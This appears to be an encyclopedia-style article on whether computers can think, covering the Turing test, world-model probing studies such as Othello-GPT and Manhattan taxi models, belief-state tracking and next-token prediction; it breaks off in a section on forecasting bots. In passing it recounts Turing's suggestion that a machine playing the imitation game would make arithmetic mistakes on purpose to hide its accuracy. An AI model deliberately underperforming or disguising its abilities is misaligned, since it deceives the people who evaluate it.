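# Whether computers can think: modelling, prediction, planning, reasoning, belief and desire in machines

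## What it means to take thinking apart

Whether computers can think is a question in the philosophy of mind and in artificial intelligence, the field that builds machines to do what takes intelligence when people do it. The question is difficult largely because "thinking" can mean several things: picturing how something works, guessing what will happen next, working out what to do, drawing a conclusion, coming to believe something, or wanting or hoping for something. A machine might do some of these and not others, so two people who agree about everything it does can still disagree about whether it thinks.

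There are two ways around this. One replaces the question with a test. The other takes thinking apart and looks for each part separately.

### Turing's test and Turing's list

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He starts from the question "Can machines think?" but sets it aside within a paragraph, because answering it from how people commonly use the words would amount to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaces it with a question about a parlour game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A computer then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

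Typing keeps voice and appearance from influencing the interrogator, who may ask about anything from chess to sonnets. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would give it away.

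A machine succeeds in the game, then, by resembling a person. Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. Passing therefore counts for much more than failing. Larry Hauser, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a qualifying test and not a disqualifying one; after all, every nonhuman animal fails it.

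Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, now do well in the game. Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), ran a randomised, controlled version with three parties. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that interrogators took GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, for the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a persona, and that the effect depends strongly on those instructions. Temtsin, in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), tested the older GPT-4 with no time limit. Only one participant misidentified the model, and people needed more than five minutes to decide. The two experiments differed in both model and time limit, so their results do not contradict each other. Millière and Buckner, in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), grant that such models reliably pass short tests of this kind, but still find opinion about their capacities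 "starkly polarized".

Turing grouped another kind of objection under the heading "arguments from various disabilities". These concede that machines may do everything mentioned so far but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, having initiative, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly, being the subject of its own thought and doing something really new. He observed that people seldom support such claims, and he attributed the claims to induction. People had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, single-purpose and with very little storage, and had concluded that machines must be like that. He also answered some of the examples individually. In discussing mistakes, he distinguished errors of functioning, as when a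 part breaks, from errors of conclusion, which a machine can make, as when it generalises from past cases and types out a false sentence.

His last remark about the list, perhaps the most useful, is that people are seldom impressed by a description of how a machine could do X, because any mechanical method strikes them as "really rather base". Anyone who lists capacities should therefore say in advance what would count as having each one, and keep to that standard when a machine meets it by dull means.

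### From one word to several capacities

The MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky spent much of his career on the other strategy. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, he described most words for the mind as "suitcase-like jumbles of different ideas". *Part IV. Consciousness* (Minsky, 2005), a draft book chapter, takes one of these words apart using a story. Joan is crossing a street to deliver a report when she hears a car. She hesitates, sprints across, and later remembers her injured knee and wonders what her friends would have thought of her if it had failed. Minsky lists 27 things Joan did, including noticing, deciding, anticipating, planning, reasoning and imagining other people's thoughts, and calls this only the start of a longer list. *Part VII. Thinking* (Minsky, 2005) treats "thinking" the same way. Minsky writes that it is "no single, definite thing" and lists some of the methods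 people switch between when they get stuck, including searching through possible actions, reasoning by analogy and breaking a problem into pieces.

*Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) discusses STUDENT, a 1965 program that solved algebra problems written in ordinary English. STUDENT usually treated "is" as "equals" and had no information linking "age" to time, yet it sometimes got the right answer. Minsky advised readers not to bother with the word "understand" and to ask whether what people call meaning might itself be a clever bag of tricks. This is good advice for an engineer, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether a machine has beliefs or desires, because people draw moral and legal conclusions from those words and will go on using them.

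Philosophers divide thinking differently. Under the heading "Intelligence, Sentience, and Values", Hauser's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties intelligence to representation, a state's being about something, and sentience to felt qualities, such as the ache of a bruise. The article returns to values later, when it discusses the complaint that machines have no will of their own or, in Hauser's word, no gumption. Many disputes about machines are really about how intelligence and sentience relate. People who say that computers do not think because they feel nothing assume that thought requires feeling. Descartes denied that animals feel because he believed that they do not think, which assumes that feeling requires thought. It is also possible to accept neither claim, as Aristotle did when he granted the lower animals feeling without thought. Hauser suggests that computers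 may be "just dispassionate thinkers".

A finer division works better for the question about machines. Seven capacities cover most of what people mean by a thinking being: modelling the world, predicting, planning, reasoning, believing, wanting and hoping. The first five belong mainly with intelligence. Wanting and hoping involve values and, on some accounts, feeling.

Other papers list the parts of thinking for other purposes. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its list from a psychological theory of human mental abilities and gives AI systems the sort of tests that psychologists give people. The systems available that autumn could solve about half, though that figure is surely out of date. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from human psychology, but warns that some parts of human cognition may not matter in machines and that machines may well have processes that people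 lack.

### What a missing part proves

People who argue from such lists seldom say what kind of list they have in mind, and a good deal depends on it.

If the items are necessary conditions for thinking, then showing that a machine lacks one of them proves that it doesn't think, however well it does on the others. But someone has to show that the item is necessary, and human cases make this hard. Minsky retells the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of Elliot, a patient who lost parts of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. Elliot still seemed intelligent, but he might spend an entire day deciding how to sort some documents, and he could no longer plan effectively even for the hours ahead. If competent planning were necessary for thinking, Elliot had stopped thinking, yet he held many hours of conversation with Damasio.

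If the items are jointly sufficient, anything that has all of them thinks. A machine that lacks one, such as hope, might still think in a way that doesn't require it, just as a street can be wet without rain if somebody has washed it. The burden of proof here falls on people who say that machines can think. An imaginary "Holist" in Minsky's chapter complains that after all the analysis somebody must still explain how the parts unite. John Searle's Chinese room, the story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding a word, raises a related objection.

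Or the items may form a loose cluster, as the signs of good health do. Something counts as a thinker if it has enough of them, and some count for more than others. A missing item then weakens the case that a machine thinks but doesn't rule it out, and there will be borderline cases that no further fact can settle. Hauser holds roughly this view when he counts the isolated abilities of computers as genuine intelligence, "albeit piecemeal and low-level".

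If no machine can hope, what follows depends on how hope relates to thinking. If hope is necessary for thought, machines cannot think, but neither can a person in complete despair, unless the requirement is only the ability to hope. If hope is just one part of a set of features that are together sufficient for thought, machines cannot qualify through that set but may qualify in another way. If thinking is a cluster of seven features, machines lack one of them. The cluster view seems closest to how people use the word "thinking", given the cases of Elliot and of animals. It still allows one or two features to be necessary, since it is hard to see how something that represented nothing could think.

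### One robot, two roads

An example makes the seven capacities easier to tell apart. A delivery robot has to reach a customer every morning and can take one of two roads. The bridge road takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 30 if it is closed, and the bridge is open on 80% of mornings. The valley road always takes 16 minutes. Normally the robot has to choose before it has any information about the bridge.

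| Capacity | Its part in the robot's work |
|---|---|
| Building a model | Holding a map with both roads, their times, and a bridge that may be open or closed |
| Predicting | Giving an open bridge a probability of 80%, and expecting arrival times to match |
| Planning | Comparing the two roads before setting out |
| Reasoning | Getting from "a closed bridge means 30 minutes" and "the bridge is closed" to "this trip will take 30 minutes" |
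| Believing | Taking the bridge to be open, and driving accordingly |
| Wanting | Having a quick delivery as the outcome that its choices serve |
| Hoping | Favouring an open bridge while the matter is uncertain, in whatever sense goes beyond the 80% |

Even if a robot does the work in the right-hand column, people may disagree about whether it has the capacity on the left. In particular, philosophers dispute what else belief and desire require.

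### Four kinds of machine that could drive it

A conventional program follows instructions that a person wrote. Turing explained the idea by comparing the machine to the human computers of his day, clerks who calculated from a book of rules. The machine keeps the rules and the working figures in its store. One component carries out single operations, and another keeps the instructions in the right order. An instruction can depend on what the store contains. For example, it can send the machine to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 holds a zero.

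The robot's program might contain little more than the line "take the bridge road", or it might contain a procedure for comparing roads. Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* illustrates the difference with the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built in the 1950s. They gave it rules about which method to try on each kind of difference between the present state and the goal, along with advice on which states were better than others. They wrote these rules without needing to know the solution themselves, so the familiar remark that a computer only does what its programmer told it to is misleading about the results of such a program.

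A reinforcement learning agent changes its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. Turing described a simple version in 1950, in which a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur and a punishment signal makes them less likely. He noted that these definitions do not require the machine to have feelings. He also noted that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the teacher can convey. Our robot would try both roads over many mornings, with a larger reward for a quicker delivery, and would settle on the one that had brought more reward. Nobody has to tell it which road to take, and its teachers may, as Turing expected, know little about what goes on inside it.

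A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers, the weights. Millière and Buckner describe how engineers make one. In pretraining, the network receives an enormous quantity of text and has to give, at each point, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one):

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the model should give most of the probability to "be". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction error over millions or billions of examples. In posttraining, engineers use example answers and human rankings of responses to train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model writes by adding a likely token to the text, then repeating this with the longer text. Given a description of the two roads, it would write a recommendation.

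Whether a given language model reasons is an open question, and its training objective alone is not enough to settle it. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. That argument leaves out posttraining, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Human brains can do algebra, even though natural selection shaped them for survival and reproduction.

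A language agent is a language model inside a loop of conventional code. The code sends the model a goal, such as getting the parcel to the customer quickly, and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a next step, perhaps a request for this morning's traffic report. The code carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the job is done. The agent's behaviour over time therefore depends on the model's weights, the record and the tools it can use. The whole agent may have a capacity that the model alone lacks, such as memory of last Tuesday's road closure.

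### Looking behind the behaviour

All four machines could drive to the bridge every morning, and nobody watching from the roadside could tell them apart. Cognitive scientists separate performance, what a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability that the task is meant to bring out. Performance is evidence of competence, but later findings can overturn that evidence. A language model may do well on a test because its training text contained the questions, as Millière and Buckner point out, or because some surface feature correlates with the right answers. The extreme case is the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that converses intelligently by looking up each reply in a huge database of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are Blockheads, because the models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text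 that appears nowhere in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount. Poor performance can also mislead. Turing's human witness would do very badly at passing for a machine because of slow arithmetic, rather than an inability to think.

One remedy is to change the task so that the rival explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose a new tunnel cuts the valley road to five minutes, making it faster than the bridge road even on a good day. A robot that compares roads will switch as soon as it learns of the tunnel. A robot with a fixed instruction will keep using the bridge, and so will one with a settled habit, at least until new rewards change the habit. Researchers have done something similar with grammar. Millière and Buckner describe models whose training text always had subject and verb side by side; the models still made the verb agree with its subject when many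 words separated them.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier they train to read a given fact from that activity. For the robot, the fact might be whether the bridge is open, on mornings when a report has come in. If the probe does well on mornings it was not trained on, the activity contains that information. The robot may still not use the information, so Millière and Buckner call this kind of evidence merely correlational.

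In an intervention, researchers go further and change the internal activity to see how this affects behaviour. The verb in a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" has to agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet". In a 2022 experiment cited by Millière and Buckner, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activity, and its subject–verb agreement got worse. That is strong evidence that the model had been using the information. Researchers could test the robot in the same way by overwriting "open" with "closed", changing nothing else, and seeing whether it turns off towards the valley. If it does, the state was guiding it. If it drives on to the bridge, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may keep the same information in a second place.

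## Building a model of the world

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by running a small-scale model of reality in the head. An animal with such a model could try several actions in it, see how each turned out, and perform only the best one. For Craik, a model had to work like the thing it modelled in the respects that mattered for prediction, but it did not have to look like it. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea.

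The delivery robot's map is a model in roughly this sense. But many things inside a machine help it succeed without modelling anything, so the term "model" needs a careful definition.

### From information to a map

The robot might have something simpler than a map, such as a memory cell that should hold a 1 when the bridge is closed and a 0 when it is open. Philosophers usually require such a cell to meet three conditions before they call it a representation, and Millière and Buckner set out these conditions for language models.

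The cell has to carry information about the bridge, which means its value has to vary reliably with whether the bridge is closed. This is a weak requirement. If floods close the bridge, puddles outside the depot carry information about it too.

The robot also has to use that information. If no other part of the program reads the cell, the cell has no effect on the deliveries. The effect has to fit the information, so changing the 0 to a 1 should send the robot to the valley road rather than make it stall in the depot.

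Finally, the cell has to be capable of being wrong, and this is the hard part. Suppose the robot sets the cell by using its camera to look for a striped barrier, and one morning a striped lorry parks in front of the open bridge. The cell goes to 1, and the robot takes the valley road and loses six minutes. The cell seems obviously wrong. Yet if a state is about whatever reliably causes it, this cell is about barriers or striped lorries, and it was right. The usual solution is to say that the cell's function is to track closures, either because a designer put it there to do that or because training kept it for doing so, and that the lorry made it fail to perform that function. Millière and Buckner add a practical check. If a wrong representation caused a mistake, a probe should find the wrong value on that occasion, and correcting the value should correct the behaviour.

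Millière and Buckner define a world model, in a deliberately undemanding sense, as a representation whose internal relations mirror relations in the system's surroundings and on which the system's success depends. A robot's road map qualifies if the links between its entries match the links between real roads, and if scrambling those links would make the robot lose its way. The second condition matters because, with enough ingenuity, somebody can find a correspondence between almost any two complicated things.

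A conventional program can easily meet this definition, since its programmer can type in the map. A reinforcement learning agent may do well without meeting it. Over many mornings, the bridge road takes an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 minutes, and the valley road takes 16. A robot that had learned only these two averages would choose the bridge every time, even though nothing inside it represented a bridge. So good choices alone don't show that a machine has a model. Nobody types a map into a language model, so researchers have to look for one.

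### A board that nobody described

The best-known search used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs across the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The moves were 60 arbitrary labels, and the training data did not state that there was a board, that C4 is next to B4, or that the discs had colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

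To test whether the model had memorised the games, Li and colleagues chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the copy's top choice of move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best place in the network. But a more powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, in which case the board would be represented in the probe and not in the network. The same kind of probe did much worse on an untrained network, with errors of at least 25%, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

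The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves the network included and legal moves it missed. On 1,000 ordinary positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity alone. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because those positions cannot have appeared in its training.

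Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each piece as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever is about to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained on that distinction read the board with 99.6% accuracy, and they could flip a square by adding to the network's activity. A linear probe can do very little computation of its own, so the sceptic's objection is now much weaker. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board.

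Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the undemanding sense. But other researchers, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, concluded that it works out the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together are usually right. Nanda and colleagues had already found that in the second half of games, the network often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may suffice late in the game. Even then, changing the board representation changed the moves as it should, with an average of 0.112 errors.

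The board representation is real because the network uses it, even though it is built from local rules. Those rules may disagree in unusual situations, which makes the representation harder to trust there.

### The taxi and the street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of trouble in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a task much like the delivery robot's. They trained language models on taxi rides through Manhattan, which they treated as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns by compass direction. Some models were trained on shortest routes and others on random ones. All of them chose a legal next turn almost every time, and a model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

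Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal next moves is weak evidence that a program has a model of the world. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up. They therefore devised two tests that look further ahead. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checks whether it allows different continuations after routes that lead to different places. A perfect map scores 1 on both. The model that learned from shortest routes scored 0.10 on the first test, and on the second it found only 20% of the continuations that distinguish two places. The model that learned from random wanderings scored 0.50 on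 the first and close to 1 on the second.

They also tried to draw the map implied by the second model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one. The weakness mattered in practice when there were detours. When the experimenters replaced just 1% of turns with the legal turn that the shortest-route model ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%.

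On the same tests, the Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, but a version trained on championship games did badly. Random games and random driving include unusual situations that experts avoid, which is probably why models trained on them learn more of the world's structure.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reopened the question for the taxis with a preprint, *World Modeling in Transformers*, which reports an almost complete map inside the random-wandering model. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activity to move the taxi's represented position to a neighbouring intersection. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position. It did so in none of the scenes without the edit,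 and in 8% when they substituted a random intersection. Streets were somewhat harder to find. Given an intersection and a turn, a probe recovered the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the incoherent-looking routes to errors in localisation. The network must represent thousands of intersections with only 1,600 numbers at each step, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one. A driver with an excellent map would make the same kind of error if he were mistaken about which corner he was on. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the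 share of legal rides rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

This rescues only one model, and only partly. With the same reinforcement, its score on the test with two routes to one place rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The models trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. In the one trained on exact shortest routes, the probe for streets was right only 23.5% of the time. So the model that was best at finding short routes had a poor street map, while the one with a good map sometimes got lost. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that it is better to ask how well a network represents its surroundings, locates itself in them and uses what it represents than whether it "has a world model".

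A street map is also simple to model, because it has a fixed number of places and no hidden forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained networks on the orbits of planets. The networks predicted the orbits well but failed to apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks. A network can therefore predict where a planet will go next without representing the force that moves it.

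### Large language models

For models that learn from ordinary text, the evidence is patchier, since nobody can write down the complete "board" that the text describes. Goldstein and Levinstein collect much of it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* In one experiment, probes recovered the positions of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama 2, which had learned only from text. This shows that the activity carries information and has structure, but a probe alone cannot show that the model uses them. Another experiment gave GPT-3 small grids with a single marked cell, and examples of how to name the cell's direction. After seeing examples only from the north and east, the model could name directions in the south and west, even when the experimenters rotated the whole naming scheme.

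In a third experiment, about causes, researchers asked GPT-4 to judge whether an object in a story was a mop. They varied what the object's maker had intended, how it was built and how somebody used it. As with people, the object's structure and use affected GPT-4's judgments more than its maker's intention did. The researchers declined to conclude that GPT-4 contains a causal model, because they had only its answers as evidence.

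Other studies have found failures. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 seating puzzles involving three people. It solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set, and it scored 0.21 on the coherence test. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found the same problem in language models, which formed representations from their prompts but sometimes failed to use them.

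### The objection from text alone

All this assumes that a network's internal states can be about streets or mops. Many critics deny this for systems that receive only text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990 with the example of somebody who tries to learn a language from a dictionary in that language. The learner goes from one unknown word to another and never reaches the things the words stand for.

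In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this objection with a story. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a hyperintelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns well enough to imitate one of the people. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it in a message. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot know what the message is about. The following year Bender and other colleagues gave a related objection its famous name when they called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning.

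Othello-GPT is a difficult case for the critics, because it too learned only from strings of symbols and still came to represent a board, but it doesn't refute them. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the game's rules work like a grammar for the lists of moves, and they also accept that structure alone cannot settle what a state refers to. Anything with 64 parts that changed according to the same rules would match the network's activity just as well as a wooden board does, so something besides structure must determine which one the activity refers to.

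Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a network's activity can be about cats because a causal chain connects the two. Cats cause people to write about them, and that writing shapes the network. The connection can also be indirect, as when a barometer represents a coming storm although it neither causes the storm nor results from it. This answers the objection that a network needs direct contact with things to represent them. It doesn't settle why the activity is about cats rather than another link in the chain, such as the web pages that mention them.

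They reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit that there is little direct evidence that language models do this, and they don't decide whether the octopus represents the catapult. They also note that many current models take in images as well as text. This narrows the objection but doesn't answer it for models that take in only text.

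According to the parrot objection, a network's internal states have the function of tracking words and not the world, because training rewards the network for predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict words, and that training would then select for it, much as evolution selects for a useful trait. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière appeal to posttraining instead. On their account, as Millière and Buckner describe it, posttraining on human preferences rewards answers for factual accuracy, among other things, and so gives some internal states the function of representing the world accurately. It follows that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. But the account gives much less reason to think that a model with only pretraining represents the world. It also depends on what the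 human judges reward, since people can reward an answer that only looks accurate.

The replies refute the claim that a system trained on text *cannot* represent the world, but they do not establish what any particular state in a language model represents. Finding that out requires the slower work of probing and intervention, and a theory of function to interpret the results.

### Following a map and trying things out on it

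Craik wanted more from a model than any of these experiments have shown. He described an animal that uses its model to try out actions it may never perform. Millière and Buckner draw the same distinction between a representation that guides the next response and one that a system can run "offline" to simulate possible futures or work out what would have happened under different circumstances.

The delivery robot could have either. If it reads "closed" in its map and turns towards the valley, the map is guiding it. To run the map offline, it would have to suppose that the bridge is closed on a morning when its map shows it open, work out that the trip would then take 30 minutes, and drop the supposition without having changed the map. It would therefore have to keep the imagined state of the bridge separate from the actual one.

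Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose its next move, but Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it plays out sequences of moves on that board. When Li and colleagues flipped a square on the internal board, the network responded correctly to a position that had not occurred in the game, but the experimenters had created that position, not the network. The taxi model also doesn't need to compare whole routes, because it can get a long way by using its map and an internal "compass" to choose one turn at a time. Beckmann and colleagues found this compass, which tracks the direction of the destination and favors turns towards it. When they removed it, the model's turns stayed legal but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations.

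## Predicting what happens next

Predicting means assigning probabilities to things one has not yet observed, whether or not they are in the future. When the delivery robot sets out, the bridge is already open or closed, but the robot's 80% probability for "open" is a prediction because it hasn't seen the bridge.

A prediction with a number on it can be marked. A common mark is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what turned out to be the case:

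loss = −ln p(outcome)

A lower loss is better. If the robot gives "open" a probability of 80%, its loss is 0.22 if the bridge is open and 1.61 if it is closed. If the robot were certain that the bridge was open and the bridge was closed, its loss would be infinite.

Of all the fixed forecasts the robot could give, the true probability of 80% has the lowest average loss over many mornings, at 0.50. The average would be 0.64 if the robot always gave 95%, and 0.69 if it always gave 50%. Pretraining a language model usually means reducing this same loss, with the next token as the outcome.

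### What a queue tells the robot

Suppose the robot can see from the depot whether traffic is queuing on the approach to the bridge. A queue forms on 20% of open mornings and 90% of closed ones. Out of 100 mornings, 80 are open and 16 of those have a queue, while 20 are closed and 18 of those have a queue. So there are 34 mornings with a queue, and the bridge is open on 16 of them. Bayes' rule puts this in general form:

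P(open | queue) = (0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 0.47

Seeing a queue lowers the probability of "open" from 0.80 to about 0.47, and seeing a clear road raises it to 0.97. Choosing which road to take when the probability is 0.47 is part of planning.

A robot that ignores the queue and always gives 80% is still well calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The robot that watches the queue is also calibrated, but it can tell good mornings from bad ones too. Log loss improves with both qualities, and averages 0.50 for the first robot and 0.32 for the second.

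### Why a predictor may need to track hidden causes

The robot can see the queue but not the bridge, and it predicts best by keeping a running estimate of the bridge's state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether networks trained only to predict the next symbol come to keep such estimates. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models, and the residual stream is the main channel of their internal activity.

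One of their illustrations is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins partway through has to work out the position in the cycle. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, they must be the fixed pair, so the next digit is random and the one after it is certainly a 0. If the first two are 1 and 0, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is a 0 only a quarter of the time. An observer predicting only the next digit could treat the two histories alike, but one who has to keep predicting must remember which occurred, because it affects the prediction after that. In the same way, training on the next token alone can lead a network to keep information about a much longer future.

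The ideal observer updates its estimate with a version of Bayes' rule that allows the hidden state to change:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η lists the probabilities of the hidden states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of how likely each state is to produce the symbol x and move to each possible next state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

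Shai and colleagues trained a network on data from a source with three hidden states and three symbols. An ideal observer's probabilities for the three hidden states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Using linear regression as a probe, the researchers found the same fractal in the network's activity. It emerged gradually during training and also appeared for inputs that had not been used to fit the regression. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled which probabilities went with which inputs.

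Another source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether those two matched. Many different histories gave the same prediction for the next digit, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal states closely followed distances between the ideal observer's probabilities (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed differences in next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

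These sources had only three to five hidden states. Ordinary text has vastly more, so a language model would have to compress its estimates, and nobody knows what it would discard. Shai and colleagues also tested only whether the right probabilities can be read from the network, not whether it carries out Bayesian updating. And only the best possible predictor must track hidden states. A network that predicts fairly well may not need to track them fully, just as the networks in the previous section predicted planetary orbits without applying Newton's mechanics.

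### "It only predicts the next word"

People often use the word "prediction" to dismiss language models. They argue that a model trained to predict the next word does nothing else, and that predicting the next word isn't thinking.

Concluding that language models only predict the next word because they were trained to do so is the redescription fallacy again. Natural selection shows that a simple objective can produce thought. But it also produced organisms that don't think, such as tapeworms, so the comparison leaves open whether next-word prediction has produced thought.

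"Only predicts" might instead describe a language model's output, which is a probability for every possible token. But the form of the output doesn't show what went into producing it. A person playing chess by post sends only a few letters and digits, however much they thought about the move.

"Prediction" describes what a model does even less well after later training. In pretraining, a probability of 0.9 for a word is a forecast of what somebody else wrote. In posttraining, engineers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly, and the same number becomes more like a tendency to write the word. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives some evidence of this change. Before posttraining, the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was noticeably worse afterwards.

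How much a model must understand depends on what it predicts and how well, so the opposite argument is also too sweeping. Shai and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

A better argument for "it only predicts" concerns where the systems fail. If learning to predict text has shaped how a model works, the model should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on a task where probability is irrelevant. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by asking GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before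 answering, did much better overall but still did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones.

People also find a familiar sentence easier to decode than a random string of words, so some effect of this kind is compatible with thinking. But the procedure is the same for every letter, and somebody who had mastered it would not do four times as well when the message was a likely one. The result suggests that GPT-4 was partly guessing what the message ought to be. Millière and Buckner describe a broader worry, that language models interpolate, performing well on cases close to their training examples but unreliably on cases far from them. Small changes in the wording or structure of a task can make performance collapse. These are good reasons to doubt a particular ability until someone has tested it on unfamiliar cases. They don't support the general argument, because a system can make mistakes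 that reflect its training and may still do more than its training target describes.

### Forecasting real events

Predicting text well doesn't guarantee predicting events well. When somebody asks a language model about an election, it writes a forecast, and the percentage in that forecast differs from the probabilities it gave to tokens while writing. Predicting events is also a cleaner test, because a model cannot have memorised answers that nobody knows when the questions open, as the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) notes about its FutureEval benchmark.

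Most of the competing programs, or bots, are language models with conventional code around them. Metaculus gives each of its own bots a question and a summary of recent news. For a yes-or-no question, it instructs the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each answer could come about before writing a percentage.

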